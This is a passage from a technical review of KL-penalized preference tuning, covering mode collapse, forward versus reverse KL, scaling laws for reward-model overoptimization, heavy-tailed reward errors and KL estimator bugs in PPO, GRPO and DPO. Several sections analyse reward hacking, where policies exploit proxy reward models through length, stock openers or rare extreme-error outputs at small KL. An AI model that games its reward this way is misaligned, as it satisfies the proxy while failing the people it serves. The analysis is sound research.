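Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with keeping tuned models fluent and diverse, while Slocum and colleagues blame it for the loss of diversity. They use different baselines. With no penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is exactly right and the model has explored every alternative. Any penalty improves on that, but a weak one helps only a little. Raising the penalty's weight, β, always moves the optimum back towards the reference model, so I would blame the loss of diversity on the small weights developers choose.

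### Splitting the penalty in two

Slocum and colleagues do have a more specific complaint, which is that one coefficient controls two different things. The KL divergence is a cross-entropy minus an entropy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is large when the policy gives responses that the reference model finds unlikely. The entropy H(π) is large when the policy's responses vary. With a single β, a developer can't ask for more variety without also asking the model to stay closer to its old habits. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each part its own weight:

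maximise E[ r(x, y) ] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

tuned odds = (reference odds)^(β/α) × (preference odds)^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β recovers the usual objective. Suppose the reference model favors one answer 90/10, and 60% of people prefer that answer. Under the usual objective, the optimal policy gives that answer 99.8% of the time at β = 0.1 and 93% at β = 1. Under the split penalty with α = 1 and β = 0.1, it gives that answer 65% of the time, because the preference odds are not amplified and the reference model has little influence.

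If the reference model is neutral between the answers, setting α = 1 makes the policy reproduce the labelers' split exactly. Slocum and colleagues describe such a policy as well calibrated, but it is calibrated to people's preferences. On a factual question that most labelers get wrong, it would give the wrong answer a probability equal to the share of labelers who chose it.

The method amounts to raising the temperature of whole responses. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities of each next token separately, which quickly produces garbled text. Flattening whole responses preserves their order, so the best response remains the most likely one. Quality can still fall, because bad strings of text vastly outnumber good ones and can together gain a lot of probability without any of them becoming more likely than a good response. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined when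 α was large, and their best results came from values between β and 1.

### Forward KL and variety

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) generalises the argument. The reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the regularizer together determine the target, and therefore how varied a perfectly trained model would be. The choice between PPO and DPO is not one of these factors. The paper's conference version concludes that the objective induces collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

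One of their examples has two good responses. The first has a reward of 0.75, and the second has a reward of 1 but is about 6.7 times less likely under the reference model. The target gives them equal probability only at a β of about 0.13. At a β of 0.05, it makes the second response about 22 times as likely as the first. A developer who wants both responses has only a narrow range of β to choose from, and a different prompt would need a different range.

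Many researchers have hoped to escape this by reversing the KL divergence. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is called reverse KL and averages over the policy's responses. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses, so it penalizes the policy for abandoning anything the reference model used to produce. The common intuition is that forward KL covers every mode and reverse KL seeks out one. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. A sufficiently flexible model can match the whole target under either measure, so what matters is the target. With a forward KL penalty, the target is

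π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one.

In the 60/40 example, the model gives the preferred answer 89% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.01 under forward KL, compared with 98% and over 99.99% under reverse KL. Both penalties allow the output to narrow as β falls, but it narrows more slowly under forward KL. When two responses have equal rewards, both penalties keep their odds the same as in the reference model, so a good answer that the reference model rarely gave stays rare relative to an equally good one that it gave often.

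As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards of all responses above a quality threshold so that the target distribution gives each the same probability. In a creative question-answering test, this produced more functionally distinct answers than GRPO, but no more semantic diversity. The adjustment cancels the reference model's influence among high-scoring responses, which seems risky when the reward model is flawed, because a bizarre response that the reward model overrates becomes as likely in the target as an ordinary good one.

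#### An apparent counterexample

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, report that forward KL preserves diversity. They trained models on mathematics and database queries, using automatic checks of correctness as the reward. In one test, the starting model could write solutions in five styles. It mostly used one after training with reverse KL, but kept considerably more of them after training with forward KL.

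These results don't necessarily conflict, because Li and colleagues didn't optimize the objective that GX-Chen and colleagues analyzed. They first sorted the prompts by how well the starting model did. On prompts that a Llama model answered correctly in at least six of eight attempts, they dropped the reward and trained the model to imitate its own saved correct answers, since minimising forward KL on saved samples is the same as supervised fine-tuning on them. On the harder prompts, they used the reward with no KL penalty. The reverse KL baseline used both the reward and the penalty on every prompt. So the comparison changed where the reward applied and which old answers the model rehearsed, as well as the direction of the KL divergence.

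The baseline followed the standard GRPO implementation. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have estimated forward KL by accident, so the baseline may not have been purely reverse KL.

The benchmark results fit a rehearsal effect, in which rehearsing old answers seems to have protected skills that the new training would otherwise have eroded. On Bird, the database benchmark used for training, the forward KL model solved 71.6% of problems at least once in 16 attempts and the reverse KL model 71.8%, both below the starting model's 75.0%. The gap was wider on Spider, a benchmark that Li and colleagues kept out of training, where the forward KL model solved 85.7% and the reverse KL model 80.6%, against 93.2% for the starting model. These results are little evidence of whether a forward KL penalty gives a more varied optimum.

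*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) includes an ablation that comes closer to testing the KL direction alone. Reverse KL worked better than forward KL on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, and the paper suggests this is because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. Higher entropy would be expected from the slower narrowing in the formula, though the ablation covers only one small model.

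Forward KL can also measure how well the policy fits the target, instead of how far it has moved from the reference model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses it this way, along with a family of measures between forward and reverse KL. The direction matters here because a real network can't match the target exactly. Minimizing forward KL tends to make the policy cover all of the target, though less precisely, while minimizing reverse KL tends to concentrate it on the part that the network can reproduce reliably.

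### When training goes further than the target

Right-or-wrong rewards help separate the effect of the target from the effect of training. All correct answers score the same, so at any β the target gives them the same relative probabilities as the reference model does. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that as β shrinks to zero, the target approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed. So if training makes some correct answers vanish relative to others, the target can't be the cause.

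GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. Their formula explains why 2 doesn't become as likely as 1, but not why it disappears.

Dymetman argues that diversity is lost because the network can't represent the target distribution. In his toy example, the policy generates sequences of three tokens, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The policy conditions only on the previous token, so it can't directly match the last token to the first. Nine sequences are valid, but at β = 0.1 the trained policy put 97% of its probability on one of them. Other policies with the same restriction were much closer to the target but produced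 more invalid sequences, and at small β even a slight gain in validity outweighs a large loss of variety. When Dymetman gave the policy enough context to represent the target exactly, gradient training still collapsed at small β. Starting from a solution found at a larger β greatly reduced the collapse, so the outcome also depends on the path training takes.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, identify a feedback loop that could produce such a path. For a simple policy that chooses among a few outcomes, they show that gradient training on reward alone changes the odds between outcomes i and j at the rate

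d/dt log( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ

where p is an outcome's probability and A is its advantage. Common outcomes get larger updates, even if the rewards are equal. Suppose two correct answers start at 30% and 20%, and a wrong one at 50%. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, this equation has moved the split between the correct answers from 60/40 to roughly 83/17.

A KL penalty can prevent collapse by adding a pull towards π*, which keeps the split at 60/40. If β is very small, the pull is weak, and a run may end long before it has any visible effect. Sinha and colleagues say that collapse is inevitable with or without KL regularization, but this is too strong, because their equation describes training on reward alone.

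Random sampling can narrow a policy too. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, all with the same reward. Each update leaves the model's parameters unchanged on average, but individual updates shift them at random. Under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, these random shifts lower the expected entropy. A similar process in biology is genetic drift, in which variants with no disadvantage die out by chance. The proof holds even when every response gets a reward of −1, so that each update lowers the probability of the response just sampled.

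The feedback loop and the sampling drift occur only when a policy keeps learning from its own fresh samples, as in PPO and GRPO but not in best-of-n or DPO on a fixed dataset. If these effects are large in real language models, PPO should lose more variety than offline DPO even when both methods have the same reward, reference model, β and target.

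## Simulations with a known true reward

Theory can't determine how quickly a learned reward becomes inaccurate as a policy moves away from its reference model. Measuring this with people is expensive, because each point on the curve requires many new judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaces the human judges with a reward model. A large "gold" model labels pairs of responses, and a smaller proxy model learns from the labels. The researchers optimize a policy against the proxy, score the results with the gold model, and plot gold reward against KL divergence to see where gold reward starts to fall.

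### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's InstructGPT set-up, with its 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one the gold model scored higher as preferred, so the labels had none of the disagreement that OpenAI saw among its contractors.

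The gold model is deliberately much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates real human preferences, which are too complex for a finite network to capture. Even with perfect labels, a small proxy can't fully reproduce the gold model.

The gold model is itself a reward model, though, and like the proxies it started from a GPT-3 model. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate confident nonsense, more of it will look like a real improvement in the simulation. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. Their main stated limitation is that the design leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the gap between the labels people give and what they want. Both problems probably make the simulated curves look better than curves for real people would.

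### Best-of-n and PPO on the same axes

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fit the gold reward, measured as a gain over the starting policy:

best-of-n: R = d · ( a − b · d )

PPO: R = d · ( a − b · log d )

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it.

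Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = e^(a/b − 1) for PPO. Best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice its peak d, which is four times the KL at the peak. PPO loses its whole gain at e times its peak d, or about 7.4 times the KL at the peak, so its curve falls more slowly relative to where it peaks.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data, rather than deriving them. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The PPO formula can't hold near the starting point because its slope becomes infinite there.

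As the proxy grew, b fell smoothly for both methods, while a single value of a fitted all the PPO runs. A larger proxy therefore delays and reduces the decline in gold reward under PPO without changing the initial rise much. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many labels made a substantial difference, but training on the same labels four times brought no improvement. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both.

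At a given KL, PPO had both gained less and lost less than best-of-n. Doubling n adds only about 0.7 nats of KL, whereas doubling the number of PPO steps roughly quadruples the KL if there is no penalty. Some of PPO's changes to the policy are also unrelated to the reward. As the theory showed, best-of-n gets close to the highest win rate any policy can have at its KL, so it reaches both the benefits and the errors of the proxy at a lower KL.

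Most of this difference disappears when the results are plotted against proxy score instead of KL. Policies with the same gain in proxy reward have similar gold rewards, whichever method produced them. However, PPO had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward early on, and later reached a higher gold peak than best-of-n. That higher peak is the clearest sign in these experiments that the method itself matters, but it comes from one environment and mostly default PPO settings.

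#### A KL penalty that worked like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments with no KL penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL, as the theory predicts, but its gold score at that KL didn't measurably improve. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier on the same gold curve, which a developer could also achieve by stopping the run sooner.

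This result weakens the case for the penalty as a protection against reward hacking, but it isn't conclusive, because Gao and colleagues warn that it may be sensitive to hyperparameters. They also note that PPO's clipping indirectly slows the policy's movement. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they couldn't explain why.

#### Noise alone doesn't make the reward fall

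Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the downturn. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, where both are normally distributed and the noise has half the variance of the gold reward. On average, each extra point of proxy score then brings two thirds of a point of gold reward, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but doesn't fall.

The gold reward falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because the policy starts producing responses outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after answers have become too long. OpenAI had seen optimized policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

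### The same rise and fall in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same decline in DPO, IPO and SLiC, none of which has a separate proxy. SLiC uses the same log-ratios as DPO but stops widening the gap between those of the preferred and rejected responses once β times the gap reaches 1. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each combination of method and model size. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

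With all three methods, the win rate rose with KL at first and then fell. Runs with a loose KL constraint often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, and got worse over the rest of a single pass. The 1-billion-parameter models reached a much higher KL at the same β, and their win rates began to fall almost immediately. IPO declined less than the other two methods, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. It also reached a lower KL at the same β, which may explain at least part of its advantage.

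Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n shape, fitted about equally well, so the result does not show that DPO behaves like PPO in particular.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so any fall in gold reward came from imperfect learning or optimization. In the DPO experiments, people labelled the pairs and GPT-4 judged the results. A model that learned the people's preferences perfectly could still lose win rate if GPT-4's judgments differed from theirs. The hump is therefore good evidence that DPO can be trained for too long, but weaker evidence about the cause.

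#### Length and other shortcuts

One possible reason is a preference for long answers in the labels. Rafailov and colleagues repeated the 2.8-billion-parameter runs with a length correction in the training objective. The correction changed the win rates possible at each KL, and with a small KL budget the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. The rise and fall remained, so length is not the only thing that DPO exploits, and the correction may even have made the fall worse.

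They also found that response length explained more of DPO's implicit reward in small models than in large ones, and more when the KL budget was small. They hypothesize that a model relies on simple features when it has little capacity or little room to move away from its reference model. If that's right, keeping a policy close to its reference model limits the total change but can increase the share of that change that comes from a crude shortcut such as length.

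The usual training statistics did little to predict any of this. Within each model size, neither the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs nor the training loss was clearly related to the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss function, which leaves too much undetermined, as in the earlier examples of responses that nobody compared. To see what training does, they trained a small network on one preference between two sequences of actions. With all three losses, the trained network gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while both sequences in the pair became less likely.

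### How much optimization the labels can support

If the proxy's errors cause the decline, more labels should allow more optimization. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, in which the achievable gain grows with

√( min{ log M, K } )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. The smaller of the two quantities is the bottleneck.

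They derive the rule from a simplified model. Every possible response has a gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of all responses suitable as answers. The overlap constant p stands for how far labels collected on one prompt help with another. Two limits then apply:

1. A policy within K nats of the reference model can gain at most σ√(2K), even if it knows every reward exactly.
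2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of these. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

Together, and with a small adjustment for prompts that none of the compared responses suit, these give

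gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a policy that come within a constant factor of this ceiling. For large budgets, the factor is at most about √2. The result still holds if the label noise follows the Bradley–Terry formula, though the factor then depends on the amount of noise.

The proof of the ceiling holds however the policy uses the labels, so the same limit applies to DPO, PPO and best-of-n. Within this model, no optimizer can make up for missing labels. The model assumes that the researchers choose all the pairs in advance and that knowing one response's reward doesn't help predict another's. But in practice, reward models generalize between similar responses, and developers can collect new labels for the kinds of responses the policy has shifted toward.

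#### A worked example

Suppose a lab has 10,000 comparisons and considers paying for 300,000. Set the overlap constant p to 1, and assume that the KL budget is large enough not to be the bottleneck. By the simplified rule, the ceiling rises by a factor of

√( log 300,000 / log 10,000 ) = √( 12.61 / 9.21 ) ≈ 1.17

Thirty times as many labels raise the ceiling by about 17%, or about 16% under the exact bound, which has 1 + 2M inside the logarithm. The KL budget needed to use the labels fully grows from about 9.2 to 12.6 nats, and each further tenfold increase in labels adds another 2.3 nats.

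The percentage depends heavily on p. If p is 0.01, the same purchase raises the ceiling by about 32%, because the lab starts with far fewer useful labels per prompt. Nobody has measured p for real prompts, so the 17% is only an illustration.

The KL figures are small compared with those of trained models. Song and colleagues' DPO summarizers moved several times as far. Under this rule, no realistic number of labels could support that much movement toward higher reward, so most of it must have come from changes that the labels didn't justify or that had little to do with reward.

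#### The experiment

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model as the gold model and trained Qwen proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model and the proxies came from different model families. The training data had up to 1,000 prompts with 300 comparisons each. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192, where the KL divergence is about 8 nats.

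For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward across ten dataset sizes M, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A line in √M explained 80.3%, and one in M explained 57.1%. This is strong evidence for slow, logarithmic growth but weaker evidence for the square root, because a line in log M explained 99.0%. The square root did significantly better only with the two larger proxies. With noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits dropped to around 95–96%, and log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy.

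Aouad and colleagues got nearly identical fits with best-of-n and with policy tilting, which produces π*, the shared optimum of PPO and DPO. They approximated π* by reweighting the same 8,192 responses, without training a policy. The agreement confirms that best-of-n and π* respond similarly to more labels. It can't show what happens when PPO finds responses that the reference model would almost never write.

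The experiment is a limited test of the formula for two reasons. First, the researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the result reflects the variety of prompts as much as the number of labels. Second, if p were 1, the 8-nat limit would become the bottleneck in the exact bound at about 1,500 comparisons, but the measured peaks kept rising far beyond that. Either p, the overlap between prompts, is much smaller than 1, or the proxies use their labels much less efficiently than the bound allows.

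The rule also describes only the height of the peak. In the theory, the ideal proxy is the average gold reward given the labels, so a policy's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward. Optimizing harder can therefore stop raising the expected gold reward, but it can't lower it. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed must come from trained proxies that are confidently wrong where they should be uncertain.

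### New labels in every round

Developers can reduce such errors by collecting labels on the optimized policy's own responses, retraining the reward model and optimizing again. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula predicts the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and the distances add up, the final gold reward increases by

b · d · log k

The benefit is larger for policies that move further, and each added round contributes less than the one before.

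Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with PPO. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled 1,000 new pairs. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxies had 70 million. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below its starting level. By the fourth, the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed considerably and the gold reward no longer collapsed, though a little overoptimization remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

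Training each new reward model on the pooled labels from all rounds worked best, as expected with up to four times as much data. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 pairs also prevented the collapse, even though they had no more labels than the first-round model. The optimizer was PPO throughout, so the change was due to the source of the labelled responses. This supports the coverage explanation over any fixed tendency of PPO to overoptimize.

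The size of the benefit may not carry over to larger systems. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, so the first-round model here was probably very weak and easy to improve on.

The starting point of each round also mattered. Restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. Continuing from the latest policy was the worst, and the average gold reward then never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy gave steady improvement, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

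The formula assumes that each round continues from the last and that the policy moves only a short way before new labels arrive. Wolf and colleagues' result seems to contradict the formula, but their experiment didn't meet the second assumption, because they ran 6,000 PPO steps per round, enough to overoptimize. By then the policy had also lost much of its entropy, so its responses lacked the variety it needed to find better ones.

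### When a small KL is no protection

The simulations so far suggest that a policy close to its reference model is fairly safe. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this safety depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors.

The proxy reward can be written as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, but no more true reward than that model.

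Suppose the reference model produces a response with an error above t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least about 10 points of proxy reward. Its KL divergence is only

0.01 · log( 0.01 / 10⁻⁹ ) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.15 nats

The policy can gain the same 10 points with an even smaller KL by producing rarer, larger errors. If the errors are above a million, it needs to produce them only once in 100,000 responses, and the KL falls to about 0.0003 nats. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution instead, producing errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred would take about 5,000 nats.

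The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both reward and KL would grow during training. Clipping the reward also removes the danger, since a bounded error can't have a heavy tail.

Changing the optimizer is less reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for a procedure that keeps only responses with proxy scores above a threshold. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed errors again leave the true reward no better than before selection. Best-of-n is safer at small n because it can make any response at most n times as probable. By contrast, the policy in the example makes some responses ten million times as probable.

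Scores from existing reward models don't seem to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found score distributions that mostly looked close to normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores under the larger model. A policy that used their best sequence 1% of the time would diverge from Llama 2 by more than 13 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. A stronger search could still find a sequence that exploits the reward model more effectively.

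So heavy tails probably don't explain the declines in the simulations. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, the gold reward should keep rising as the penalty weakens. Since Gao and colleagues saw it fall, Kwa and colleagues conclude that error and quality are related. They can be related even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, only middling responses have noisy scores, so selecting for very high scores picks out middling responses with large positive errors. However strict the selection, average quality ends up no more than one standard deviation above the mean.

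### What the KL term in the code penalizes

Even where a KL penalty would help, a training program may not apply the penalty that its developers intended. Nobody can compute the KL divergence exactly for a language model, because it involves every possible response, so programs estimate it from samples. Two estimates are common, known as K1 and K3:

K1 = log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

K3 = log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + π_ref(y) / π(y) − 1

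The K1 and K3 estimators both equal the KL divergence when averaged over the policy's own responses, but K3 usually varies less from sample to sample. PPO usually subtracts the estimate from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss and differentiates it.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that the second option generally gives the wrong gradient. The policy's weights affect the KL divergence by changing both the log-ratio of each response and which responses the policy samples. Automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed, so it misses the effect on sampling.

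For K1, the remaining gradient is the average of ∇log π(y) over the policy's responses. This equals the gradient of the policy's total probability, which is always 1, so the average is zero. The reported loss includes a KL term, but the term applies no penalty and only adds random noise to the gradient. For K3, the extra term π_ref/π leaves the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Two programs with the same β can therefore train toward visibly different models, as in the earlier 60/40 example. For responses of many tokens, the usual token-by-token version of K3 doesn't match the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

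Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared all four combinations by training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems:

| Estimate and place | Penalty on average | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The intended reverse KL | Stable, best results |
| K1 in the loss | None | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL plus an unwanted term | Partial or complete collapse |
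| K3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable, weaker results |

At a β of 0.05, the Qwen model trained with K1 in the reward scored about 6% higher on mathematics tests, in relative terms, than the one trained with K3 in the loss, and 19% higher on science questions outside its training. For the Llama model, the advantages were about 16% and 4%. The rewards came from automatic checks of the answers, so these experiments don't show how the choice affects hacking of a learned reward model.

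The difference also depends on how far the policy moves from its reference model. Tang and Munos found that K1 in the reward's gradient and K3 in the loss gave similar results on mathematics when the policy stayed close to the reference, where forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a distant 70-billion-parameter one, K1, which gives the correct gradient, steadily reduced the KL divergence, while K3 made little progress.

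The results of a comparison between "PPO" and "GRPO" can therefore partly reflect a difference in KL penalties. Gao and colleagues' main curves don't have this problem, because those runs used no KL penalty and measured KL only to plot it.

### The same KL, used differently

Plotting reward against KL accounts for how far each policy has moved, but Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting the proxy reward or the true reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL.

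Two policies can have the same KL divergence from the reference model even if one has changed only how it opens its answers. Suppose the reference model opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly!" A policy that opens every answer that way, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. Returning the best of about 270 samples from the reference model gives the same divergence.

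The proxy score is a better axis for comparing PPO with best-of-n, since both optimize the same proxy. It doesn't work for DPO, because DPO's implicit reward is defined by the policy itself and changes throughout training. None of these simulations trained PPO and DPO on the same labels and scored them with the same gold model, so the similar shapes of the two methods' curves can't show which one overoptimizes more.

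Comparing each method at its peak gold reward requires no common axis. By that measure, PPO did better than best-of-n in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But a developer who has only the proxy can't tell where that peak is.

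## Benchmark comparisons on the same data

Unlike the simulations, several benchmark studies train PPO and DPO on the same preference pairs. These studies have no gold reward and instead judge the finished models by tests such as school mathematics, programming and factual questions, or by asking another AI model which of two chat responses is better. In most of them, PPO or a related method does better, but the size of the lead varies greatly with the task, and few of the studies change only the optimizer.

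### PPO before and after tuning

In early 2024, DPO models led many academic benchmarks, while the best-known commercial systems, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO. Xu and colleagues, who also devised the three-response counterexample, asked whether PPO would do better on those benchmarks with better settings.

For dialogue, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant responses. Average scores from a reward model not used in training were 0.532 for the SFT model, 0.611 for the DPO model and 0.718 for the PPO model. GPT-4 compared the DPO and PPO models' responses to 100 prompts and preferred PPO's on 42, DPO's on 30 and neither on 28. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in five, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. Human raters also preferred PPO,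 by 45% to 29%.

Three settings mattered for PPO. Advantage normalization rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard mean and spread. Larger batches average out more noise in each update. The third setting replaces the frozen reference model with a moving average of the policy's own past weights. The table shows results as these changes are added one at a time. APPS scores are the share of that benchmark's programming problems that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved within five attempts.

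| | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

On dialogue, even untuned PPO scored well above DPO, and tuning added almost nothing. Tuning mattered much more on programming, where untuned PPO halved the SFT model's score and tuned PPO improved it. A researcher who tried PPO on code with small batches would reasonably have concluded that the method doesn't work.

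The moving reference model also changes the effect of β. The KL penalty now ties the policy to a recent version of itself instead of the SFT model, so the policy can move further from the SFT model at the same β. Xu and colleagues say they made the change because a fixed reference model can hold the policy back on hard tasks. Some of PPO's lead on code may therefore come from letting the policy move further from the SFT model.

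The programming results are also further from a same-data comparison than the dialogue results. PPO made 16 passes through the problems, and its reward came from running test cases on each new program. On CodeContest, a harder set of competition problems, DPO trained on a fixed collection of correct and incorrect programs and made only one pass because its results were already getting worse. The DPO model solved none of the test problems and often wrote meaningless code, while the SFT model solved 15.2% and PPO solved 22.4%. APPS comes closer to a same-data comparison, because DPO trained on the model's own programs, labelled by the same test cases. DPO still fell to 34.2% on introductory problems. PPO's advantage grew with model size. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO scored 29.4% on those problems, slightly below the SFT model's 30.0%.

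A third test, on a safety dataset called SafeRLHF, shows how much DPO's result depends on what surrounds the loss. Starting from a model trained on general instructions, PPO produced safe responses 99.5% of the time and DPO 55.4%. Xu and colleagues then left the DPO loss alone and changed the inputs:

- Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe responses raised DPO's safety rate to 71.8%.
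- Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%.
- Removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, at a large cost in helpfulness.

These changes closed over 90% of the original safety gap, though PPO remained much more helpful. PPO's performance also depends on its data. When Xu and colleagues trained on only one subset of HH-RLHF, PPO's dialogue reward fell from 0.718 to 0.602, slightly more than the gap between PPO and DPO on the full dataset.

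### Better data or a better optimizer

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the two effects side by side in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, and trained it separately with DPO and PPO on each of five preference datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs they used for DPO, and PPO generated its responses to the same prompts. They then evaluated the models on eleven benchmarks, grouped into six categories.

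The paper's abstract reports that PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics, and that good preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. People often compare these figures, but they come from different tasks and have different baselines, so they don't show that data matter about three times as much as the optimizer. The 2.5% is the difference between two preference-tuned models, while the 8% is a preference-tuned model's gain over the SFT model, which had no preference training.

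The full results allow a fairer comparison. Averaged over all six categories, PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average and 1.2 at most. With DPO, the average difference in score between pairs of the five datasets was 2.9 points. By this measure, switching datasets changes the score about four times as much as switching optimizers.

That ratio changes from task to task. On coding, the average difference between two datasets is 3.5 points and the average difference between PPO and DPO is 2.9, so the two choices matter about equally. On truthfulness, the figures are 7.2 and 3.4. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's:

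| Dataset | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | All six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
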